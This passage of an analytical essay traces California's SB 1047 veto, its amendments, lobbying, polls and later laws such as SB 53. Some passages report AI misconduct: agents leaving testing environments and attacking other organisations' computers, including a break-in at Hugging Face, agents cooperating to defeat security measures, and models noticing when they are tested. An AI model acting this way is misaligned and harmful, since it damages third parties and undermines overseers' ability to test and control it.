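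The phrase "basic functions" is also misleading because, as Mowshowitz noted, the bill didn't regulate functions. Once a company had met its duties and released a model, the airline could use it without doing anything further. Newsom did have a point about a company that wanted a very large model only for simple tasks, since it would have had to meet the same duties as everyone else, though someone who stole that model could use it for other purposes.

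A law on uses could also cost more, because it may apply to every hospital, bank and shop that uses AI, while SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers. This prospect alarmed Dean Ball, who pointed out that one of Newsom's own executive orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

The scenario in the last row of the table has since happened. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had deployed the agents in any environment, high-risk or not, which counts heavily against Newsom's argument about deployment. But the Hugging Face incident supports his argument about size, because McCandlish said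 that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left it outside regulation. SB 1047 used the same threshold and might have missed it too.

Newsom responded in September 2026 by asking state agencies how to require a shutdown capability, an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Two months later his administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage, including training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). He still objected to covering only the largest models but no longer held that the danger lies mainly in deployment.

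### What would have counted as evidence?

Parts of the veto message concern evidence of risk. Newsom praised federal work on "demonstrable risks", wanted protection against "actual threats", and contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". At a San Francisco conference earlier that month, he had asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. These remarks are close to Lofgren's position, although Newsom never called catastrophic risk unlikely.

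Requiring a risk to be demonstrable is hard to reconcile with Newsom's promise not to wait for a catastrophe. If a risk becomes demonstrable only when somebody gets hurt, the state has to wait. The two statements are consistent only if other evidence counts, such as a test in which a model plans a working attack. Newsom didn't specify what a trajectory analysis should measure or what result would justify a law. In a press release the same day, he referred to "potentially catastrophic risks" and announced that a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, would help produce the analysis (Governor of California, 2024).

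Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. He was too confident, since even the professors who supported him had conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. He could have argued that the bill would have produced evidence. Companies do most of the testing, and SB 1047 would have made them record it and publish redacted audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting, and recommends laws that generate evidence for later decisions. Limited evidence is therefore a better argument against the bill's fines and its ban on some releases than against its testing requirements.

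Newsom's later conduct suggests that he did care about evidence. In his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat security measures and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. Given such incidents, he asked for stronger rules than he had accepted before. However, Kuang attributes this change to growing public alarm. The same incidents both provided evidence and caused alarm, so it is hard to tell which changed his position.

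### Lobbyists, Pelosi and the last caller

Many of the bill's supporters thought the reasons in Newsom's veto message were a pretext. Mowshowitz asked whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold, and answered "Of course not." Newsom objected that the bill left out smaller models, but weeks earlier he had warned of its "chilling effect". Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The fact that Newsom didn't raise them then is weaker evidence of bad faith, because governors often don't comment on a bill until it reaches them.

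Better evidence came a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where people deploy them, so he evidently didn't think either feature was enough to rule out a law. His position could still be consistent, since SB 53 demands less of developers and a crude threshold therefore matters less. But in that case he must have cared a good deal about how much SB 1047 demanded of developers, which he barely discussed in the veto message.

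Both sides lobbied hard. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight Californian members of Congress opposed the bill, an unusual intervention in state legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking for a veto, while more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to sign. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". She offered no evidence that Newsom had changed his mind or, if he had, why.

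In September 2024, Newsom told a newspaper that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but it is an odd remark from someone with a settled objection to compute thresholds. It suggests that he was undecided only weeks before the veto, though it doesn't identify who spoke to him last.

Nancy Pelosi is often suggested as an influence on the veto. She was a former Speaker of the House who represented San Francisco, and in August she had publicly called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom also called it "well-intentioned", but politicians often say this about bills they oppose, and the idea that she influenced him is conjecture. If she or her colleagues in Congress did persuade him, it wasn't by arguing that California should leave the subject to Washington, because he rejected that argument.

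Mowshowitz also suggested that Newsom was thinking of a run for president. This too is conjecture, and presidential ambition would explain signing the bill almost as well as vetoing it. Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support for the bill, so a governor planning a run would have had reason to consider voters as well as donors.

Newsom was probably worried about what the bill would do to California's leading AI companies, a simpler explanation that fits his own words better. He told the San Francisco conference that he wanted regulation "that supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", and he said near the start of the veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Mowshowitz listed this first among his possible explanations, and it doesn't depend on a secret phone call having taken place. It is also consistent with Newsom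 having meant part of what he wrote, as Ball thought he did.

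## Did people change sides when the bill or its description changed?

In mid-August 2024, six weeks before the veto, Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 to answer its critics. Their reactions to the amendments help show why they had opposed the bill. Critics who opposed it because of a clause he removed should have softened afterwards, but the changes gave no reason to soften to those who thought the danger from AI was imaginary.

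### The August amendments

Calvin listed the changes for the bill's sponsors. Five of them answered common complaints:

- Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator, and moved its main powers to the existing Government Operations Agency.
- He removed the penalty of perjury.
- He replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".
- He narrowed pre-harm enforcement, so that the Attorney General could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
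- He exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

Wiener also made smaller concessions. Developers had to set out their specific tests before release rather than before training, and the bill no longer required them or cloud providers to offer uniform prices. But some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, the state's rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misled the public could face fines. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be halfway between the original and the version it had proposed.

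| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not support the bill "in its current form" | Thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Opposed | Praised "great improvements", still opposed |
| OpenAI | Had not announced a position | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress, California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed since at least April | Opposed |
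| Dean Ball | Opposed | Thought that important flaws remained, still opposed |
| The three sponsors | Supported | Supported |
| State Senate | 32–1 in favour | 30–9 in favour |

Anthropic was the only major critic to change its position. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener made a list of changes, and he made many of them. Anthropic already took catastrophic risk seriously, and its position depended on the bill's design. Its shift is weaker evidence about the other critics, because Wiener had tailored the amendments largely to Anthropic's list. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complained about this in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought the changes might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers,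 and called them "more about optics than substance".

Brookings thought that narrowing pre-harm enforcement made the bill much less protective, yet all three sponsors kept campaigning for it, evidently because they preferred a weaker law to none.

Senate support for SB 1047 fell by only two votes between May and August, while votes against it rose by eight. According to The American Prospect, seven of the 40 senators didn't vote in May, and only one didn't in August. Unless some senators moved towards the bill, at least six of the eight new opponents had not voted in May. A bill needs 21 yes votes to pass the Senate, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no. The main change was that more senators were willing to oppose the bill openly, even though it had become weaker.

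### Faults that the amendments left

Many opponents objected to things that Wiener hadn't changed. On 27 August, eight groups, including the Chamber of Progress, Engine and the free-market R Street Institute, asked Newsom to veto the bill. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they accepted that supporters had adopted the amendments "in good faith", but said the bill's basic mistake was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. This is an objection to the bill's design, but Wiener could have met it only by writing a different bill, so the amendments didn't test whether meeting it would have changed the groups' position.

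The Chamber of Progress had been consistent about this. In April, it had already accused the bill's authors of misdirecting their anxiety about harmful uses of AI (Chamber of Progress, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, warned in April that fines "could amount to many millions" (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener later limited those fines, but the chamber still opposed the bill, so the threat of early fines can't have been its only reason. In a coalition letter of 23 August, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, complained that the amendments "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns", beginning with liability.

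Critics also doubted that Wiener had abolished the regulator. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a newsletter post, said he had eliminated it "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. The post was wrong about the renaming, because the board already existed and Wiener enlarged it from five members to nine. But the Government Operations Agency inherited the regulator's main powers, and Anthropic worried about the agency's power to write rules for auditors. Auditors had to check whether a company had taken reasonable care, so those rules might indirectly dictate what companies put in their protocols. Anthropic also noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

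Ball still listed many faults in the bill. One was that California's Attorney General could have demanded companies' full safety documents. Companies sometimes test models for weapons risks with federal agencies, and the results may be classified, so Ball thought that handing over the documents might break federal law. Lawmakers could have closed this gap with a short exemption.

Yet Ball wasn't sure that such faults explained his own reaction. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had found Anthropic's proposals sensible and had hoped for a compromise. When he saw the amended bill, he wondered whether he was just "coming face-to-face with any compromise" on something he had always considered fundamentally flawed. If Ball couldn't tell how much each fault mattered to him, the faults other opponents listed are a poor guide to what would have changed their minds.

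### Doubts that no amendment could remove

The eight groups also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical", citing a study that concluded that large language models can't acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were true, a person could still use a model to attack a power grid. But a group that believed the harms were theoretical had no reason to support a cheaper way of preventing them.

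Lofgren's opposition to the bill can't have depended on its "kill switch" provision, because she still opposed the bill after she dropped that argument. In her 7 August letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, she spent several sentences criticizing the provision. Wiener disputed her reading four days later and then clarified the text. On 19 August, she and Eshoo wrote another letter opposing the bill, which didn't mention kill switches.

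In both letters, she complained that the bill lacked a basis in evidence and raised concerns about open-source development. In the second, she added the argument that California should defer to Congress. It is hard to tell whether this had mattered to her all along or whether she turned to it as other objections became weaker.

### Money

Supporters often blamed the opposition on commercial interest. The American Prospect added up what Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna had each received from their 20 largest donors over their careers. AI companies and investors had given the three more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together these donations made up nearly half of the total. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million.

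These totals cover whole careers and include donations from employees. All three politicians represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would probably receive money from technology workers and worry about technology jobs even if nobody had tried to influence them. The magazine also reported that Nancy Pelosi's household had held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If the bill had lowered the value of those shares by a hypothetical 0.1 per cent, the household would have lost between $16,000 and $80,000, which seems too little to explain her opposition.

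Commercial interest better explains the positions of companies and investors. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, and Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies, though both had invested in OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten quotes an article pointing out that Fei-Fei Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which her op-ed against the bill did not disclose.

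But companies with similar interests took different sides. OpenAI and Anthropic sold competing products and would have had to follow the same rules. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to follow them too, endorsed the bill on 26 August. Some opponents had claimed that the largest AI companies wanted the law in order to crush smaller rivals, but Astral Codex Ten pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

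OpenAI announced its opposition a week after Wiener had made the bill less burdensome, which is hard to explain if the company cared mainly about the cost of compliance. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener answered that the company's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill". Some companies may have feared the precedent more than the provisions. A researcher at a leading AI company told The American Prospect that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad", and the magazine argued that many in the industry badly wanted to avoid going from voluntary promises to enforceable duties. If that was OpenAI's motive in 2024, it had changed its mind by 2026, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules.

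Opponents made similar accusations. From the New World claimed that the bill served the billionaires who fund groups concerned about extinction. Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks, who helped write the bill, of a conflict of interest because he held a stake in an AI company. He gave away the shares, worth about $20 million according to Astral Codex Ten, and continued to support the bill.

### Attention that came late

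Opposition grew in August partly because many people had only just noticed the bill. Lofgren told Wiener that she hadn't expected it to move quickly and felt obliged to comment now that it had. She and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom on 15 August, the day the amendments came out, and Pelosi followed on 16 August. Most of them were reacting to a bill that had been public for six months, but they made up their minds as it was being amended.

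Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had "underrated" the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens until very late in the process. From the New World said the changes should have come in April. An earlier compromise might have won over people who had not yet taken a public position, since politicians and companies find it embarrassing to reverse themselves two weeks after signing a letter. It would probably not have won over the trade groups, which already opposed the bill in April.

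Late attention also makes the August amendments a poor test of whether changing the bill changed people's positions. In the same few weeks, the bill became weaker, better known and much closer to becoming law. Someone who liked the amendments might still have campaigned harder than before, because a veto was now the last chance to stop the bill.

### What did the bill actually say?

Some of the dispute was about what the bill's text meant, rather than about risk or policy. In September, Brookings identified four claims that it thought misrepresented the bill, including one opponent's warning that the state would get "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. The table compares each claim with the text and gives a more defensible version of the objection.

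| Claim | What the text said | A better objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause catastrophe | Developers needed reasonable assurance, which did not mean certainty, and later reasonable care | Nobody knew which tests would be enough |
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury required a knowingly false statement, and Wiener later removed the penalty | Officers had to swear to uncertain predictions |
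| The kill switch would end open-source AI | The duty covered copies under the developer's control, although the June wording was ambiguous | The duty of care for altered copies could still discourage open releases |
| The bill regulated small businesses, start-ups and academics | It covered developers who spent over $100 million training a model or over $10 million fine-tuning one | A few start-ups spend that much, and many others rely on large companies' open models |

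The drafters deserve some of the blame for the confusion over the kill switch, but Brookings thought that Wiener had amended the bill partly to satisfy people who had misread it. From the New World, by contrast, took the removal of the perjury clause as proof that researchers really had been at risk of arrest. The removal can't settle which view is right, since a legislator may drop a clause because it is dangerous or because defending it would lose more votes than the clause is worth.

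Some opponents kept describing the bill the same way after its text changed. On 30 August, two weeks after the bill's standard changed to reasonable care, the trade groups SIIA and CTA still told Newsom in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that developers would have "to anticipate and mitigate every way" someone might misuse their models. From the New World still warned of fines large enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company", though almost no individual or small company could afford to train a covered model.

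Other opponents read the text more closely. The eight groups pointed out that the $100 million threshold depended on average cloud prices, which are hard to establish because large customers negotiate private discounts. A company that paid $80 million for computing that would cost $120 million at published prices might not know whether the law applied. But the bill let developers rely on a reasonable estimate, and a company that spent $20 million or $500 million could be sure.

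Misreadings of the bill may have mattered most when they reached people who had no time to study it. The article quoted by Astral Codex Ten notes that both Pelosi and the eight members of Congress cited Li's op-ed, which claimed that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI. Pelosi could have picked up a misreading from the op-ed without misreading the bill herself.

### Six polls

Pollsters came closest to testing how the bill's description affected people's views. Most respondents knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster told them, and pollsters described it very differently. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran four of the six polls in the table, one of them with Ball.

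| Poll (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI, early August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophe | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision, August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on small start-ups and companies leaving the state | 28% support, 46% oppose |
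| AIPI, later in August | AIPI | California voters | Safety tests and liability, in the same words as July | 70% support |
| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered US voters | Tests and safeguards against attacks on the power grid, biological weapons and other disasters | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| AIPI and Ball, September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | Protocols, audits and a state board, with arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

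In the Chamber's poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than half as many as the state has. Just after this, they read that the law could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", with no mention of catastrophes. Wiener called the poll a "push poll", meaning propaganda presented as a survey. The Chamber replied to The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. The poll's figure for the fines was about right for a covered developer, but hardly any small start-ups could have been covered.

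YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) was slanted the other way. It mentioned the disasters and the "reasonable safeguards", but no costs or arguments against the bill. One of the bill's sponsors had paid for the poll, as Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) disclosed. The 80 per cent in that title comes from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign the bill, with no "not sure" option.

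Supporters led by 66 points in YouGov's poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's, a difference of 84 points. YouGov's use of a national sample probably doesn't explain much of that gap, because David Binder Research had found 77 per cent support among Californian voters given nearly the same description.

The fairest wording came from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, because Ball, who opposed the bill, helped write the questions. Supporters led by 37 points, close to their 39-point lead in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI had written the earlier question alone, but its wording doesn't seem to have tilted the result much. When people heard about both the risks and the costs, most supported the bill. But later in the joint poll, the lead shrank to 26 points when respondents chose between the two sides' arguments, and to 15 when they also learned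 which public figures were on each side.

The polls also covered parts of the bill's design. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* found that 69 per cent of respondents wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only afterwards. Respondents also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, by 56 per cent to 16. Wiener gave up the division and most pre-harm fines less than two weeks later, so he was clearly trying to satisfy companies and legislators rather than the voters in this poll. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64 per cent of the technology workers in its July sample supported the bill.

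Wording mattered just as much on whether California should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal government would handle AI policy best, and 25 per cent chose the states. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34 per cent wanted only federal rules. Someone could consistently choose the federal government in the first poll and California in the second if they preferred a federal law but would accept a Californian one in the meantime.

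These polls can't show whether risk or design divided the people who fought over SB 1047. The pollsters didn't randomly assign different wordings to people in the same survey, so differences in dates, samples and earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents who had just read about biological weapons would also naturally have them in mind when they answered. Lofgren, Ng and Bengio, by contrast, had heard both sides' arguments for months and still disagreed. Most respondents also held their views loosely. In July, 59 per cent supported the bill, but only 47 per cent said their representatives should vote for it, and 38 per cent weren't sure.

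## What happened when California tried a different design?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Gavin Newsom signed another of Scott Wiener's bills on catastrophic risk from AI. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, had the backing of two of SB 1047's three sponsors but required much less of developers. Critics who had opposed SB 1047 because of its design should have found SB 53 easier to accept, while those who thought the danger imaginary, or who wanted states to stay out of the subject, had little reason to change their minds.

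### "Trust but verify"

Three people led the group of experts that Newsom announced on the day of the veto: Fei-Fei Li, who had written an op-ed against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Other contributors came from both sides of the earlier dispute. Joseph Gonzalez, who had helped organise the academics' letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported the bill, reviewed a draft.

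The group published its conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June. It took no position on any bill. Some harms from AI, such as scams and fake pornography, were already well documented. The group found "unclear but growing evidence" for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and most of its advice was about how a government should act in that situation.

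The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that simulations, hostile testing and comparisons with other industries should count as evidence, along with observed harm. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Newsom's veto message had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" without settling what counted as evidence.

The comparisons with other industries led to the slogan "trust but verify". Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research on smoking, and energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally. In both cases, those who knew most about the danger had a reason to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a government should draw on a company's expertise but have its claims checked independently, though they didn't accuse AI companies of the same motives. They recommended that developers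 publish more about their safety practices and tests and report incidents, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Each measure would also produce evidence for later rules.

Newsom had objected to regulating models based on their size, but the group he appointed called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and accepted them provided that officials could update or replace them.

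### A bill that grew and then shrank

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Wiener added transparency rules in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the experts' report may have given him "the green light" to do so.

That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed strengthening the bill by requiring developers to undergo yearly audits from 2030 and disclose whether they could shut down their models. The 2030 date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Neither requirement reached the final text. The committee also proposed exempting companies with revenue below $100 million, a threshold the legislature later raised to $500 million.

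The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45–7, in a preliminary count. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Although the 2024 election had replaced some senators, the Senate supported this milder bill about as strongly as the more demanding SB 1047, which it had passed 30–9 in its last vote. The important difference was that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

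### The two texts

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature with the law as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
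| Duty of care | Reasonable care, and no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | None; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Liability | Attorney General could seek damages, including punitive damages; other laws still applied | No new damages; other laws still apply |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
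| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down models it controlled | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents; general law protects the rest |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
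| Public computing | A plan for CalCompute, if the legislature paid for it | The same |

SB 53 would hardly affect the San Francisco company from the earlier examples, which spent $150 million on training a model. If its revenue is below $500 million, it must only report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so the company could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to meet these requirements.

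Under SB 53, the company needs a safety framework if it earns more than $500 million, but it decides what the framework contains. Suppose the framework again leaves out the tests that would have caught the gang's trick for getting help with an attack on the power grid. The company has been honest and done what it promised, so the Attorney General has no case. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could probably have asked a judge to order the missing tests.

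The attack wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because $600 million of damage is too little. SB 53 also covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision, and here a gang carried it out with the model's instructions. The July draft had included models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the final text does not. Similarly, SB 53 requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 53 therefore covers a narrower set of dangers than SB 1047 did, which makes it a less tidy second test of how far the dispute was about risk and how far about design.

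SB 53 is stricter in one respect. The Attorney General can fine a large developer for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the final version of SB 1047 allowed fines for breaching the main safety duties only once there was harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's approach is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, without the part that made developers share liability for a catastrophe.

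### Who changed sides?

| | SB 1047 after its amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed it |
| Anthropic | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance |
| Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Absent from the Senate's list of opponents |
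| TechNet, CCIA, California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed an earlier draft |

Newsom and Ball changed their positions the most between the two bills. In his signing statement, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ball also supported SB 53, but its milder design may not be the only reason, because he had also come to expect faster AI progress.

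Anthropic's position had to change less, since it had nearly endorsed SB 1047. On 8 September 2025, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" (Anthropic, 2025). That is a harsh description of a bill that listed no approved tests and let developers write their own protocols. SB 1047 had some technical requirements, such as the shutdown capability, but Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that companies like itself could probably manage the burden. The phrase fits the July 2024 draft better, because that draft would have created a new regulator to oversee developers' protocols.

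In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI repeated its argument about which government should regulate AI. It warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that made it much harder to build housing. OpenAI didn't dispute that AI was dangerous. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by allowing the state's Office of Emergency Services to let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents, if that standard is at least as strict as California's.

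On 9 September, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) listed eight opponents, all business associations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were not listed. Their absence doesn't prove that they had changed their minds, because a company can object through its trade association, and Google and Meta are members of one of the listed opponents, the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

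The associations' positions barely changed. The California Chamber of Commerce was "opposed unless amended" to SB 53 in July. By September the legislature had dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold, but the Chamber was still listed as an opponent. The Chamber of Progress, writing about an earlier draft, complained of "hypothetical" risks, called a threshold based on computing costs arbitrary and predicted that developers would leave the state. It had said much the same about SB 1047, although SB 53 had no duty of care and no ban on releases. The bill's design evidently didn't decide these groups' positions. They may doubt the danger, or they may oppose almost any new duty for their members. Their letters are consistent with either explanation.

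Four of SB 1047's supporters were flexible about design too. In April 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig signed a letter, published by the non-profit Fathom (2025), in favour of another Californian bill, SB 813. At that stage, SB 813 proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies accredited by the Attorney General would set safety standards, and developers who joined would gain "certain legal protections". SB 1047, which the four had backed a year earlier, would have let the state sue careless developers for damages. They seem to have cared more about having some law against catastrophe than about how it was designed.

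### What else had changed by 2025?

In SB 53, Wiener removed the duty of care, the audits, the shutdown rule and most of the possible penalties all at once, so even if the new design won Newsom over, we can't tell which of these he had objected to. Several other things had also changed during the year, and they may have influenced him instead.

One difference from SB 1047 was that AI had become more capable. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in a test, and that OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. New evidence also suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might underestimate the danger. The governor now had more of the evidence he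 had asked for. But the legislature weakened SB 53 over the summer by taking out the audits and narrowing the definition of a catastrophe, which suggests that fear of AI was not the main force behind the bill.

The experts' report also made SB 53 easier to sign. Newsom had asked for the report, and the sponsors matched the bill's provisions to the report's recommendations one by one, so rejecting the bill would have been awkward for him. The content of the advice and the political cover it gave him both favored signing, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

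The threat of federal preemption may have weakened some opponents' resistance. A company that expects Congress to override state laws soon has less reason to fight a mild one, and a company that expects Congress to fail may prefer a mild law that other states can copy. Opponents may also have been tired of fighting. This is a guess, but it is plausible because many companies were already publishing safety frameworks and had little to gain from a second expensive campaign against a requirement to do so.

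### New York's governor makes a similar choice

Something similar happened in New York. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with the text of SB 53, California's later law.

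Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. They gave up the ban and accepted lower maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. In return they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", and a new office to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended law.

Both governors accepted rules on disclosure but rejected a ban on dangerous releases. This is better evidence about design than SB 53 alone, because it singles out one clause. But the two results aren't independent, since Hochul could use California's law as a ready-made compromise and the companies lobbying her knew that Newsom had settled for less.

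SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but the public still can't see much of how it works. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by the same date whether to change the thresholds, but it can't change them itself, which was one of the things Anthropic had wanted to improve.

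California has since returned to outside checks, which SB 53 had mostly left up to the companies. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed a later version of SB 813 along with AB 1405. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to approve and regulate "independent verification organizations" that can judge the risks of AI systems, and to write the criteria by January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. California is now building the auditing profession first, whereas SB 1047 would have required yearly audits when there were hardly any qualified auditors.

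### Anthropic asks for more than it had resisted

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still recommending transparency rules, Semafor reported. He already thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he wanted binding rules, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release or reverse it.

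According to Quartz (2026), Amodei's proposal covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on research. The government could overrule a company's judgment of its own models under this plan. SB 1047 had left that judgment to each company, even though opponents attacked the bill for policing developers too closely.

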